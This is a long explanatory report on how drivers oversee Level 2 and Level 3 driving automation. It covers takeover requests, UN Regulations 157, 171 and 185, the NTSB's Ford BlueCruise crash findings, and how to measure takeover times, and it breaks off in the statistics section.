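# Human oversight of driving automation: how to measure whether drivers can take over

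## What the driver is asked to do

Many cars now steer, brake and accelerate by themselves for long stretches of motorway, but depend on a person to take back control when the automation reaches its limits. Human oversight means watching the system, or being ready to respond to its signal, and driving safely after taking over. To know whether drivers can do this, engineers and regulators have to find out how long drivers need to take over compared with the time they get, how often the car fails to detect that a driver is unfit to drive, and whether the tests cover the conditions in which the system runs.

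The usual vocabulary comes from *J3016* (2021), published by the engineers' association SAE International. It defines six levels of automation, from 0 to 5, based on who steers and controls speed, who watches the road and responds to events, and who handles the "fallback", meaning whatever must be done when the automation cannot carry on. At Level 2, the car steers and controls speed, and the driver must watch the road all the time. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under set conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 system handles its own fallback and needs no driver to take over.

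Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, studied how car users, manufacturers and policymakers use these levels, and found that those groups don't understand the levels as clearly as the scheme defines them. The confusion is understandable, because Levels 2 and 3 look the same from outside, with someone sitting behind a wheel that turns by itself.

### Two jobs in one seat

The person using a Level 2 system is a supervising driver. SAE International (2021) states in a public chart, "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged." This applies even when the driver's feet are off the pedals and, in some cars, their hands are off the wheel. Ford's BlueCruise, for example, has a hands-free mode for mapped motorways. The US National Transportation Safety Board discusses this mode in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation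 Mode* (2026), a report on two collisions. A supervising driver must still watch the road, monitor both the traffic and the system's behaviour, judge whether conditions suit the feature, and correct its errors without being prompted. SAE International gives the example of a driver who brakes after seeing that the cruise control is not keeping its distance in a bend.

A person using a Level 3 system is called a fallback user and is not driving while the system is on. The fallback user may read or watch the car's screen, as far as national traffic law permits, and does not have to check the system's work. They must stay awake and in the seat so that they can respond to a takeover request, the car's signal that the driver must resume control. (SAE International's term is "request to intervene", and the term in UN rules is "transition demand".) According to *Road vehicles — Human performance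 and state in the context of automated driving* (2020), a technical report from the standards body ISO, neither sleeping nor leaving the seat is acceptable at Level 2 or 3.

SAE International uses the word "receptive" to distinguish the fallback user's job from that of a driver who must keep watch. A person can be receptive to a fire alarm without watching it. A fallback user must be receptive to takeover requests and to obvious faults in the car, even when no request comes. For example, the fallback user should act if a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to one side, but isn't expected to notice if the glass drops out of a door mirror.

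Both kinds of system are on the road, so a driver's job can change from one car to the next. Level 3 has had an uneven start, though. Matta reports in *BYD gegen Mercedes* that Mercedes-Benz is dropping its Level 3 Drive Pilot, which worked at up to 95 km/h, from the new S-Class, while the Chinese carmaker BYD tests Level 3 at up to 120 km/h. CNA reports in *Mercedes gets German approval for assisted point-to-point driving* that Mercedes-Benz has meanwhile won German approval for a system that assists the driver from one address to another.

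### Where the system works, and how it leaves

Every Level 2 and Level 3 system has an operational design domain, which is the range of roads, speeds, weather, light and traffic in which its makers designed it to work. For an imaginary motorway system, the domain might be a road with a barrier between the two directions, clear lane markings on both sides, no pedestrians and no roadworks, at up to 95 km/h, in daylight and no more than light rain. All of these conditions must hold at once, so the system would be outside its domain on a dry, clearly marked road at night.

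The operating domains of Level 3 systems can be narrow. In December 2025, China approved its first two Level 3 models for sale. According to UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system*, a Changan saloon is limited to 50 km/h on designated expressways in Chongqing, and an Arcfox to 80 km/h on three routes in Beijing.

SAE International expects a Level 3 system to refuse to start outside its domain and to send a takeover request when it is about to leave. A Level 2 system need not do this, so the supervising driver has to check that the car is within the domain. Ford's hands-free mode, for instance, requires a mapped road and visible lane markings, but a work zone does not by itself switch the mode off. In one of the two crashes that the NTSB investigated, the Ford was travelling hands-free at 72 mph in a Philadelphia work zone with a 45 mph limit.

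A car can leave its domain because of a planned or an unplanned event. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers Level 3 lane keeping, defines a planned event as one known in advance, such as reaching the motorway exit on the chosen route. The car can send its takeover request for these in good time. An unplanned event is expected to happen at some point, but the car doesn't know in advance when or where. Examples are roadworks, bad weather, an approaching ambulance, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. The car can send its request only when its sensors detect the problem, so their range limits how much warning the driver gets.

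Some changes are too brief to count as an exit from the conditions the system is designed for. SAE International describes a Level 3 car that drives through a short stretch of faded lane lines by following its map or the vehicle ahead. When the lines disappear again for longer, it sends a takeover request. A failed radar can also trigger a takeover request, even when the road and weather are suitable.

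### A Level 3 takeover, step by step

For example, a Level 3 car is travelling on a motorway at 90 km/h (25 metres a second) while the fallback user reads the news on the central screen. Roadworks, which are outside this system's operational design domain, close the lane ahead.

The car's sensors detect the cones from 250 metres away, and the software classes them as a limit. The car then issues a takeover request, which is a light on the dashboard with a sound or a vibration. The lead time, which many studies call the time budget, runs from the request until the driver must be in control. Here it is ten seconds, the time the car needs to cover 250 metres. The takeover time runs from the request until the driver's first deliberate steering, braking or other defined act of control. Any delay in classifying the cones shortens the lead time, and slowing down lengthens it. At 72 km/h, the car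 takes twelve and a half seconds to cover the same 250 metres.

The fallback user hears the alert, stops reading, looks up, and puts their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals. The driver also has to work out which lane is closing, whether another car is alongside, and whether to brake or merge. ISO divides this transition into sensory, motor and cognitive parts, and the cognitive part is the hardest to time. A camera can record when the eyes reach the road, and a sensor in the wheel can record when the hands arrive. No comparable sensor records when the driver understands the scene, which may be after both hands are on the wheel.

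The measured takeover time ends when the driver brakes and steers left, but the takeover continues. The system has to release control, either immediately or after a short delay, and the driver has to merge, settle the speed and stop any weaving. Takeover quality measures how safely the driver handles the car and the situation after resuming control.

If nobody responds, the car may stop by itself, which is called a minimum risk manoeuvre. The UN rules make this a condition of Level 3, but SAE International does not. Whether the car stops or is left uncontrolled when the fallback user is asleep can therefore depend on where the manufacturer sought approval.

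### The same roadworks at Level 2

A driver is supervising a Level 2 car through roadworks where the old lane markings are still visible beside the temporary ones. The car follows the old markings towards the cones, and no warning light comes on. ISO uses a nearly identical example to illustrate a silent failure, an error the automation makes without warning the driver. The term covers faults and also design limits, where every component works as intended but the car still does the wrong thing.

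When the car issues no takeover request, the driver must do the steps that the car performed in the Level 3 case. The driver must already be watching the road, see the car drift, recognise the drift as an error rather than the system's ordinary wandering within the lane, and decide to step in. Only then does the driver act and steady the car, as in the Level 3 case. The time available depends on the road situation. Without a request to start the clock, an experimenter must choose another starting point, such as the moment when the error first becomes visible.

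One night in February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling hands-free at about 75 mph (120 km/h) in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio. The car in front changed lanes quickly to avoid a stationary Honda, and the Ford hit the Honda, killing its driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because at long range the sensors may mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and unnecessary sudden braking is also dangerous. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this limit. The NTSB concluded that the driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen, and relied too heavily on the automation. Even a driver looking ahead would have had to work out within seconds that the car was not going to brake.

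### Four ways for oversight to fail

Each of the following failures needs its own measurement, since a system can do well on one and badly on another.

- The driver is unavailable and the car does not detect it. An unavailable driver is one who could not respond in time to a takeover request, for example because they are asleep, ill or out of the seat. Detecting this is the job of the driver monitoring system, a set of sensors and software, usually built around a cabin camera, that judges the driver's state. Its miss rate is the share of truly unavailable drivers, or episodes, that it fails to detect in the time allowed. That figure means little without the false alarm rate, which is how often the system flags a driver who is in fact available, as a share of cases or per hour. A monitor that flagged everybody would miss nobody, and drivers would soon ignore it.

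- The driver responds too late. The measurement here is takeover time against lead time, and averages can hide the problem. If most drivers need far less than the lead time, the failures will come from the slowest drivers and the shortest lead times, so the test has to compare those.

- The driver responds in time, but badly. Takeover quality captures this. In Philadelphia, moments before the Ford struck two stopped cars, the driver of a Hyundai Genesis swerved around them, lost control and hit the roadside barriers. Whatever was controlling the Genesis until then, its driver reacted soon enough and still crashed. A stopwatch would have recorded a success.

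- The driver never notices that a response is needed. This is chiefly a Level 2 failure, and takeover time cannot register it, because a driver who does nothing produces no time to record. The useful figure is the share of silent failures, staged in a test, that drivers notice and correct before harm would follow. At Level 3 the same thing happens when a fallback user misses the request, or misses a fault in the car that triggers none.

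Each of these figures depends on the conditions in which it was measured. A takeover time measured on a dry road at noon may not hold for roadworks at night in rain. Testers therefore divide the operational design domain into scenario classes, which are groups of situations similar enough to test together. They also report scenario coverage, the share of the domain that the tests represent, counted by conditions or by driving time. If coverage is poor, most of the domain is untested, even when the miss rate is low.

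### Why a responsible person in the seat is not evidence

Most of these failures can happen with a qualified, legally responsible person behind the wheel, so that person's presence alone is not a reliable safeguard. The official terms can obscure this because they define people by their assigned role, not by how well they perform it. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021), the joint edition of the SAE classification, explains that "role" means the role the design expects a person to play. Under this definition, a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver, and a fallback user who falls asleep is still the fallback user.

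A manufacturer assigns a level of driving automation according to what it intends the system to do, and SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could verify the assignment. A Level 3 label therefore means that the design depends on someone who can take over. The classification was never meant to measure whether people in that seat actually can.

The two Ford crashes show that a driver can be responsible for the driving while providing no effective oversight. Both drivers were in their seats and responsible throughout, and both cars had driver monitoring, yet neither driver braked. In San Antonio, the driver's brief glances at the road were enough to reset the timer for the distraction warning. Two crashes cannot show how often supervision fails, since nobody investigates the drives on which an attentive driver corrected the car.

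Holding drivers responsible may still do some good, because a driver who expects to be blamed has a reason to pay attention. But that motive does not shorten takeover time or make a silent failure visible, and it may weaken when the automation seems to need little help. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 systems, leaves responsibility with the driver at all times. It also warns that drivers are likely to supervise a better system less closely, and therefore requires the car to monitor them.

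## Writing the requirement and what current rules ask for

No test can contradict the statement "the driver can take over", because it leaves open which driver, on what road and how quickly. An engineer who wants a test that a car can fail has to fill those gaps. For a Level 3 motorway system, the requirement might read:

> After at least 20 minutes of automated driving, at least 99% of licensed drivers resume control within 10 seconds of a takeover request, and then stay in lane without braking harder than 5 m/s². This holds in every scenario class in the operational design domain, and the tests show it with 95% confidence.

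The figures are only examples, but the wording now specifies the population of drivers, the conditions, the lead time, the success criterion, the allowed failure rate and the confidence level.

The test drivers should represent the people who will buy, borrow and rent the car. A manufacturer's own engineers know the system and expect the takeover request, so their results are weak evidence of how a 70-year-old in a hire car would respond. Drivers who never respond have no takeover time, but the tester must still count them as failures.

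Conditions need the same care, because the overall failure rate can be low even when failures are common in some conditions. Suppose 95% of the trials take place on dry roads by day, where 0.5% of takeovers fail, and 5% take place at night in rain, where 20% fail. The overall failure rate is only about 1.5%. The example therefore applies the 99% to each scenario class separately. The driver's activity before the request is also a condition, since a driver who has been reading for 20 minutes may be less ready to take over than one who has glanced at a map.

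The lead time to test is the shortest the system will ever give. The success criterion must be something instruments can record, such as lane position or braking. The limit of 5 m/s² in the example comes from UN Regulation 157, which classes any harder braking by the automation as an emergency manoeuvre.

A failure rate needs a unit, such as failures per takeover request. If 100,000 cars each issue one request a day, a rate of 1% per request means 1,000 failed takeovers a day. Whether that is tolerable depends largely on what the car does when the driver fails to take over. More failures are tolerable in a Level 3 car that can stop safely by itself than in one that cannot.

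The confidence figure reduces the chance that a system passes by luck. A system that fails one time in four would still pass ten trials in a row about 6% of the time, so ten passes out of ten are weak evidence that a system meets a 99% requirement.

The driver monitoring system needs its own requirement that sets a maximum miss rate, a maximum false alarm rate and a time limit for detection. At Level 2, timing starts when the automation's error becomes visible, and the driver succeeds by correcting it before it causes harm.

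### UN Regulation 157: a timetable for the car

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 lane keeping on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions. The 01 series of amendments, in force since 4 January 2023, raised the speed cap from 60 km/h to 130 km/h. Above 60 km/h, the car must be able to change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, so that it doesn't always have to stop in a live traffic lane.

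The car first checks that the driver is there. If the driver has been out of the seat for more than a second, or unbuckles the belt, the car must issue a takeover request.

The car must then treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate criteria have each confirmed availability within the last 30 seconds. The regulation's examples of criteria are blinking, eye closure, a conscious movement of the head or body, and an input to a control that only the driver uses. As soon as the car classes the driver as unavailable, or can no longer monitor two criteria, it must give a distinctive warning. If the driver does not react, the car must issue a takeover request within 15 seconds.

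The takeover request consists of a light plus either a sound or a vibration. Any film or game on the car's own screens must stop when the request begins. Within 4 seconds the request must escalate and, unless the car is stationary, include a vibration or another signal that the driver can feel. The car keeps driving throughout and may slow down, but it must not stop unless the traffic situation requires it.

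A minimum risk manoeuvre must not start until at least 10 seconds after the request. The car switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s², although it may brake harder for very short periods to rouse the driver. After the car stops, the driver cannot use the system again until someone restarts the engine.

At 130 km/h the car covers 36.1 metres a second. If the driver falls asleep immediately after the car confirms they are available, the longest permitted delays add up as follows.

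| Event | Time since last confirmation | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Car judges the driver unavailable and warns | 30 s at the latest | 1.08 km |
| Takeover request | 45 s at the latest | 1.63 km |
| Request escalates | 49 s at the latest | 1.77 km |
| Minimum risk manoeuvre begins | 55 s at the earliest, if the car used all the time allowed before the request | 1.99 km |
| Car stops, braking steadily at 4 m/s² | 64 s | 2.15 km |

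The 55 seconds is the sum of two maximums (30 and 15 seconds) and a minimum (10 seconds). A car may classify the driver as unavailable much sooner, and a manufacturer may let the request run for longer than 10 seconds. If the driver leaves the seat, the manoeuvre can begin about 11 seconds later, after the car has travelled about 400 metres.

All these figures assume that the monitoring works. If the software classifies a sleeping driver's nodding head as a conscious movement, and a second criterion also wrongly indicates that the driver is available, the 30 seconds start again and the car gives no warning. The timetable limits how long a car may take to react after detecting that the driver is unavailable, but it does not limit how often the car may fail to detect this.

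Before a planned event, such as the motorway exit, the car must request a takeover early enough that it could stop completely before the event if the driver didn't respond. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres during the 10-second wait. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres, so the request must come at least 19 seconds and about 520 metres before the exit. If the manufacturer chooses to brake at 2 m/s², the car needs 28 seconds and nearly 690 metres.

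The regulation sets no such margin for unplanned events. The car must issue the request as soon as it detects the event, and the regulation otherwise requires only that the driver get "sufficient time" for a safe transition. Suppose the sensors detect a blocked lane 250 metres ahead, as in the earlier roadworks example, but the car is travelling at 130 km/h. At that speed it would reach the obstruction in 6.9 seconds. To stop in time at 4 m/s², it must start braking within 2.4 seconds, long before the 10 seconds have run out.

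This is consistent, because the car must still avoid the obstruction. Regulation 157 requires the system to stop for a blocked lane at any speed at which it may operate, whether or not the driver has reacted. The harder cases are events that impair the automation itself, such as the onset of heavy rain or the loss of lane markings. The car then has to keep driving for at least 10 seconds in conditions it has just detected as beyond its limits. After a severe failure of the vehicle or the system, the minimum risk manoeuvre may start at once, so the fallback user may not get the 10 seconds.

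Regulation 157 also defines when a takeover has succeeded. During a takeover request, the system switches off if the driver, holding the wheel, steers, brakes or accelerates firmly enough to override it. It also switches off if the driver takes hold of the wheel and the car confirms that they are attentive. Any one of three signs of attention is enough: a gaze mainly on the road ahead, a gaze at the mirrors, or a head movement directed mainly towards the driving task. The test doesn't check whether the driver has noticed other traffic, so a driver who grips the wheel, looks ahead and then steers into the next lane without seeing the lorry there has still completed the handover under the rule.

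The manufacturer must justify its choice of criteria for the monitoring system with documented evidence and satisfy the technical service, the organisation that carries out the approval tests. The provisions on availability and takeover do not set a maximum miss rate, a minimum share of drivers who must respond within the 10 seconds, or the number of people on whom the manufacturer must test the system.

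### Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

Regulation 157 covers one kind of system on one kind of road. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes vehicle standards, adopted two texts on automated driving systems in general. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations of their kind.

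UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 share most of their technical content but differ in legal force. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary written shortly before the vote, explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, and that these countries recognise one another's approvals. The EU, Japan and South Korea belong to that system. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group, including the United States, China and Canada, whose members each decide what to put into national law.

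Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a treaty notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the member countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than one-fifth of them object.

Both texts apply to Level 3 and above. A manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, mainly through a safety case and an audited process for managing safety. A safety case is a structured set of claims about the system, with arguments and evidence for each. According to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), part of a website that tracks vehicle rules, the drafting group's Japanese co-chair said in March 2026 that the texts rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New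 Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's analysis, likewise notes that the global text sets no single "bright-line" performance metric.

According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explainer from a vehicle-security company, an "ADSF-1" feature needs a fallback user, while an "ADSF-2" feature does not. Before an ADSF-1 feature hands over control, it must verify that the fallback user is ready. If the user is missing or does not respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the safe state that a minimum risk manoeuvre is meant to reach.

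To assess readiness, the car monitors whether the user is "suitably engaged". The criteria include contact with the steering wheel and gaze. A late edit to the global text, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), specifies that the user must be looking at the area relevant to the driving task. The edit also put a deceleration of 4 m/s² into an annex table on the automatic stop, matching the figure in Regulation 157.

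#### The October 2026 proposals

For a meeting in Sydney in October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, submitted amendments to tighten the handover rules. GlobalAutoRegs summarises them.

The first problem the proposers raise is that the adopted text does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins. Takeover time is measured from that moment, so two manufacturers could measure the same driver and report different times. The proposers want an early "please get ready" notice to fall outside the handover, so that a manufacturer can warn the user in advance without starting the takeover-time measurement.

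Under the amendments, the car would signal throughout the handover with a light plus a sound or vibration, and would strengthen the signal if the user did not re-engage within an expected time. Films and games provided by the car would stop when the handover began. The car would give up control gradually as the user took over, and could take it back if the vehicle became unsafe. If time ran out and the user was still not suitably engaged, the car would end the handover, bring itself to a safe state and tell the user why. An ADSF-1 feature with too little time for a handover would have to stop the car by itself rather than hand control to an unprepared user.

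Regulation 157 already contains several of these rules. It sets 4 seconds for the escalation and at least 10 seconds before the car begins to stop. The summaries of the proposals refer to "an expected time" and "the time available", so a manufacturer would still have to work out and defend the figure for its own system.

The proposals go further than Regulation 157 in another respect. To count as suitably engaged, the user would have to be physically able to operate the controls, rather than merely touching the wheel, and to have shown an appropriate response to the transition. The second condition could bring takeover quality into the rule, depending on how the drafters define "appropriate".

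#### Evidence for the fallback response

Regulation 185 also requires manufacturers to test the fallback response, but the guidance on how to do this has become less specific. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes an April 2026 proposal by the European Commission on what counts as "sufficient" testing. The proposal encourages manufacturers to explain their choice and number of scenarios, but removes earlier references to the number of users and to statistical methods for assessing sample size. The stated reason is that the range of scenarios depends on the use case and the operational design domain. That is a good reason not to set one number of scenarios for everyone, but a weak reason to drop the number of users, since any claim about how drivers respond depends on a sample of drivers.

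The guidance isn't final, but the World Forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Britain has pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no provision for assessing them. An authority can hold a manufacturer to such a requirement only by deciding for itself what counts as a failure.

### National versions in China and the United States

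China has been quickest to put the global approach into binding national law. Its representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the national regulation builds on the global draft but adds more detailed provisions. The standard, GB 44721-2026, covers Level 3 and Level 4. GlobalAutoRegs gives its publication date as 30 July 2026, and it will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. If the fallback user of a Level 3 system fails to take over, the car must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes to do so. The two models that China approved in December 2025 therefore came to market before the standard was published.

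In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published the global draft for comment in January 2026. Its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country that has signed up to the system is expected to start incorporating some or all of an adopted text, and must notify the UN in writing if it decides it cannot. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, with a comment period that runs to July 2027. Possible chapters include the safety case and the interface between the car and its user.

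### Level 2: what "visually engaged" leaves out

UN Regulation 171 already requires cars with Level 2 systems to monitor the driver. In 2026, UN negotiators endorsed further rules that allow hands-off driving. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the main safeguard is the requirement that the driver remain "visually engaged".

When a driver is allowed to let go of the steering wheel, a sensor that detects whether someone is holding it provides no evidence about the driver. The car then depends mainly on the cabin camera, so the camera's miss rate matters more than when both checks were available.

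ETSC objects that people are poor at this kind of supervision and may have only a moment to correct an error. The objection is sound, but ETSC gives no figure for how often drivers fail. A warning that brings a driver's eyes back to the road may still prevent many crashes.

A driver can also look at the road without recognising an error, and a camera cannot detect this. A testable Level 2 requirement would have to cover recognition too, for instance by specifying that 95% of drivers must correct a staged lane-keeping error before the car leaves its lane. A visual engagement rule measures whether drivers are looking at the road, which they need to do to correct the error, but not whether they correct it.

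### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU adopted its general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, in 2024. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-trust it, and step in or stop it. These abilities seem similar to those expected of a supervising driver or a fallback user.

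Article 14 does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles, because Article 2 excludes products covered by the EU's vehicle approval laws from most of the act. Articles 107 and 109 oblige the European Commission to take the act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it later writes detailed vehicle rules on AI safety components. A carmaker therefore has to follow the oversight principle only in the form the Commission gives it in those rules. Even where Article 14 applies in full, it does not specify how often human overseers must succeed.

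### What the Level 3 rules fix and what they leave open

The six parts of a testable requirement make it possible to compare the two UN approaches to Level 3.

| Part of the requirement | Regulation 157 | Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Population of drivers | Not specified | For the manufacturer to justify |
| Conditions | Barrier-separated roads without pedestrians or cyclists, up to 130 km/h; the manufacturer declares what triggers a request | The operational design domain that the manufacturer defines |
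| Lead time | At least 10 s before the car begins to stop, except after severe failures; otherwise "sufficient time" | The time available for the transition, which the manufacturer has to defend |
| Success criterion | Hands on the wheel plus one sign of attention, or a deliberate override | User "suitably engaged", including wheel contact and gaze |
| Allowed failure rate | None stated | No single metric; at least as safe as a competent and careful driver overall |
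| Confidence | None stated | A proposed edit to the guidance removes references to sample-size statistics |

Both approaches are weakest in the last two rows. Regulation 157 specifies to the second what the car must do when a driver fails to respond, but a car could comply even if half its users regularly missed the request to take over. Regulation 185 requires an argument that the whole system is safe, but a manufacturer could make that argument with very little evidence about fallback users.

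Fixed numbers are easy to check and enforce. A technical service can time a 4-second escalation with a stopwatch and get the same result in Germany and in Japan. That consistency matters under the UN approval system, because a country that recognises another's approvals accepts the judgement of that country's authority. If a car takes 17 seconds to move from the warning to the takeover request, the manufacturer can't argue that the delay was reasonable in context.

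A fixed lead time can also be wrong. Ten seconds may be ample for a driver who is watching the traffic and too short for one who has been working on a laptop. Once 10 seconds is the legal minimum, a manufacturer whose car could safely continue for 30 has less reason to offer the extra time. Regulators would have to choose a figure for systems that nobody has built yet, and the group that maintains Regulation 185 has a mandate to keep its rules technology-neutral. A safety case lets the manufacturer fit the lead time to the speed, the sensors and the tasks it allows the fallback user to do. It also puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which holds the data.

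The drawback of a safety case is that its quality depends on the people who read it. An authority with few specialists may accept an argument that another would reject, and outsiders usually can't see the evidence. Regulators know that authorities may differ, and have set up a workshop on applying Regulation 185, which first met on 15 October 2026. Its guidance is meant to make different authorities interpret the text in the same way. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the international federation of motoring organisations, raises the related concern that proof that a vehicle can do the driving does not show that an everyday driver will know how to use it safely.

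A rule can require a number without setting its value. Regulation 185 could oblige each manufacturer to state in its safety case which drivers it tested, in what conditions, with what lead time, how many failed and how certain the result is. Authorities could then compare cars, and regulators could use the data to set a minimum later. This would preserve flexibility, because manufacturers would still choose and defend the values. The group drafting the second phase of Regulation 185 has time to consider such a duty, as it first meets in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

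## Measuring how long drivers need

To check that 99% of drivers resume control within 10 seconds, a tester has to time many takeovers. However, researchers start and stop timing at different moments, and many publish only an average, which is little help in judging the slowest drivers' times.

### Starting and stopping the clock

Timing normally starts at the first light, sound or vibration of the takeover request. This works only if the driver cannot see the hazard sooner. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 experiments and excluded 16 records that presented two triggers at different moments. In one, drivers could see the obstacle three seconds before the request, so it was unclear which they had reacted to. Staged warnings cause a similar problem. If the car shows an icon and adds a chime two seconds later, timing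 from the chime makes every result two seconds too short.

Researchers differ more about when to stop the clock. ISO's definition runs from the request to the start of manual driving, and Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, found two readings of it. Some studies stop the clock when the driver is physically ready, for example with hands on the wheel. Others wait for the first deliberate steering or braking. The choice can change the result by seconds, as in this imaginary takeover by a driver who was reading:

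| Event that stops the clock | Time since the request |
|---|---|
| Eyes reach the road | 0.9 s |
| Hands reach the wheel | 1.8 s |
| Driver presses the button that switches off the automation | 2.3 s |
| Driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal past 10% | 3.2 s |

At 130 km/h the car travels 83 metres between the first event and the last.

Liang and colleagues prefer the last kind of ending. They argue that the time drivers take to get their hands and feet ready changes little between scenarios, so it is a poor measure of how hard the takeover was. The thresholds of 2 degrees and 10% are common, but other researchers use the acceleration of the steering wheel instead. No threshold suits every situation. A driver who grabs the wheel clumsily may turn it by 2 degrees without meaning to, and one who takes over on a straight, empty road may have no reason to steer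 or brake. Under Regulation 157, a takeover can also end with hands on the wheel and a glance at the road, which happens before the first deliberate steering. A manufacturer therefore has to state which ending its figures use.

A trial in the UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) illustrates the danger of stopping the clock too early. In University College London's simulator, the clock stopped when the driver first used the wheel or pedals. In Loughborough University's, it stopped when the driver said "Ready to drive". After playing Tetris on a handheld phone, the London drivers had a median takeover time of 3.74 seconds and the Loughborough drivers 4.39 seconds. But only 12% of the London drivers had fully stopped playing and put the phone away, compared with 83% at Loughborough. Some of the quick London times came from people who were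 driving with the game still running. The trial can't isolate the effect of when the clock stopped, because the simulators also differed, Loughborough had only 24 drivers, and the gap in times could be due to chance.

The safest practice is to record all these moments for every takeover. Another researcher can then recalculate the result with a different ending.

### In the simulator, on the track and on the road

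*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a typical simulator trial. The simulated car drives itself at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway while the participant does a memory task. Between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation starts, at a moment the participant cannot predict, the car requests a takeover because of a collision seven seconds (194 metres) ahead. The participant must drop the task at once, take control and steady the car.

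The UK trial gave drivers more time. The researchers analysed data from 87 drivers, who each made eight runs. In each run, the car drove itself for two to four minutes while the driver read a magazine, solved a puzzle, watched a film, or pretended to eat popcorn, using cotton balls. The car then requested a takeover, either for roadworks or because congestion had cleared. The researchers told drivers to take over as soon as they felt "ready and safe", and gave them 30 seconds to do so.

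Drivers ordered to take over immediately show how fast they can do it, while drivers invited to take over when ready show how long they choose to take. A regulator interested in emergencies wants the first figure, but drivers in their own cars behave more like those invited to take over when ready.

Most studies use simulators because testers can show every driver the same hazard and let some of them crash. Simulators are good for comparing conditions, such as whether drivers are reading or watching the road, but less reliable for predicting how many seconds drivers would need in a real car, because nobody in a simulator fears being hurt.

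On a test track, the driver sits in a real car and feels real braking, and the tester can still stage an emergency with a soft obstacle. But the road is artificial, with little or no other traffic, and drivers expect something to happen. Track and road trials are rare. According to Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, two of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis took place on test tracks and three on public roads.

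In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) took eight professional driving assessors into Dutch traffic jams in a converted Renault Espace. Each assessor sat in the back, behind a dummy steering wheel and a screen with a live view of the road, while a hidden professional driver in front drove as a Level 3 system would. The assessors received 88 takeover requests in all and responded by pressing two buttons on the wheel.

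The trial took place in real traffic, and the assessors spoke their thoughts aloud. Several were confused when they saw no reason for a takeover request, and they searched for the cause. This suggests that a car could save its driver time by giving the reason. The researchers did not report takeover times. The dummy wheel could not steer the car, and the researchers could not safely have staged a crash ahead, so this kind of setup cannot replace a simulator or a test track for studying urgent takeovers.

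Few of these trials are directly comparable. *PADA-AD Test*, which describes a standard takeover test developed for the German car industry's research association, explains that researchers each use their own scenarios, side tasks and procedures. A half-second difference between two published averages may therefore be due only to differences between the tests.

### Why the mean misleads

Takeover times cluster at the low end, with a long tail of slow ones, because nobody takes over in much less than half a second but a few drivers take very long. *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction* reports 304 takeovers in a Level 3 experiment, with a mean of 3.98 seconds and a range of 1.10 to 16.30 seconds. In the UK trial, times ranged from 0.70 to 24.40 seconds.

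Drivers who crash come mainly from that tail, so test results should include the high percentiles and the share of drivers who do not take over within the lead time. The 99th percentile is the time within which 99% of drivers have taken over, and the example requirement in the previous section is based on this figure.

A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows the familiar bell curve, describes this shape reasonably well. It needs two numbers. One is the median, *m*, which half of the drivers beat. The other is the log standard deviation, *σ*, which expresses how widely drivers differ. If *σ* is 0.5, a driver one standard deviation slower than the median takes about 1.65 times as long. The share of drivers slower than a time *t* is

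> P(T > *t*) = 1 − Φ((ln *t* − ln *m*) / *σ*)

where Φ is the share of the standard bell curve below a given point. The 99th percentile is *m* × exp(2.326 × *σ*).

The table compares two imaginary groups of drivers, both with a *σ* of 0.5. This value is realistic. In 14 studies that published both the mean and the median takeover time, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was on average 1.123 times the median, which corresponds to a *σ* of 0.48 in a log-normal distribution.

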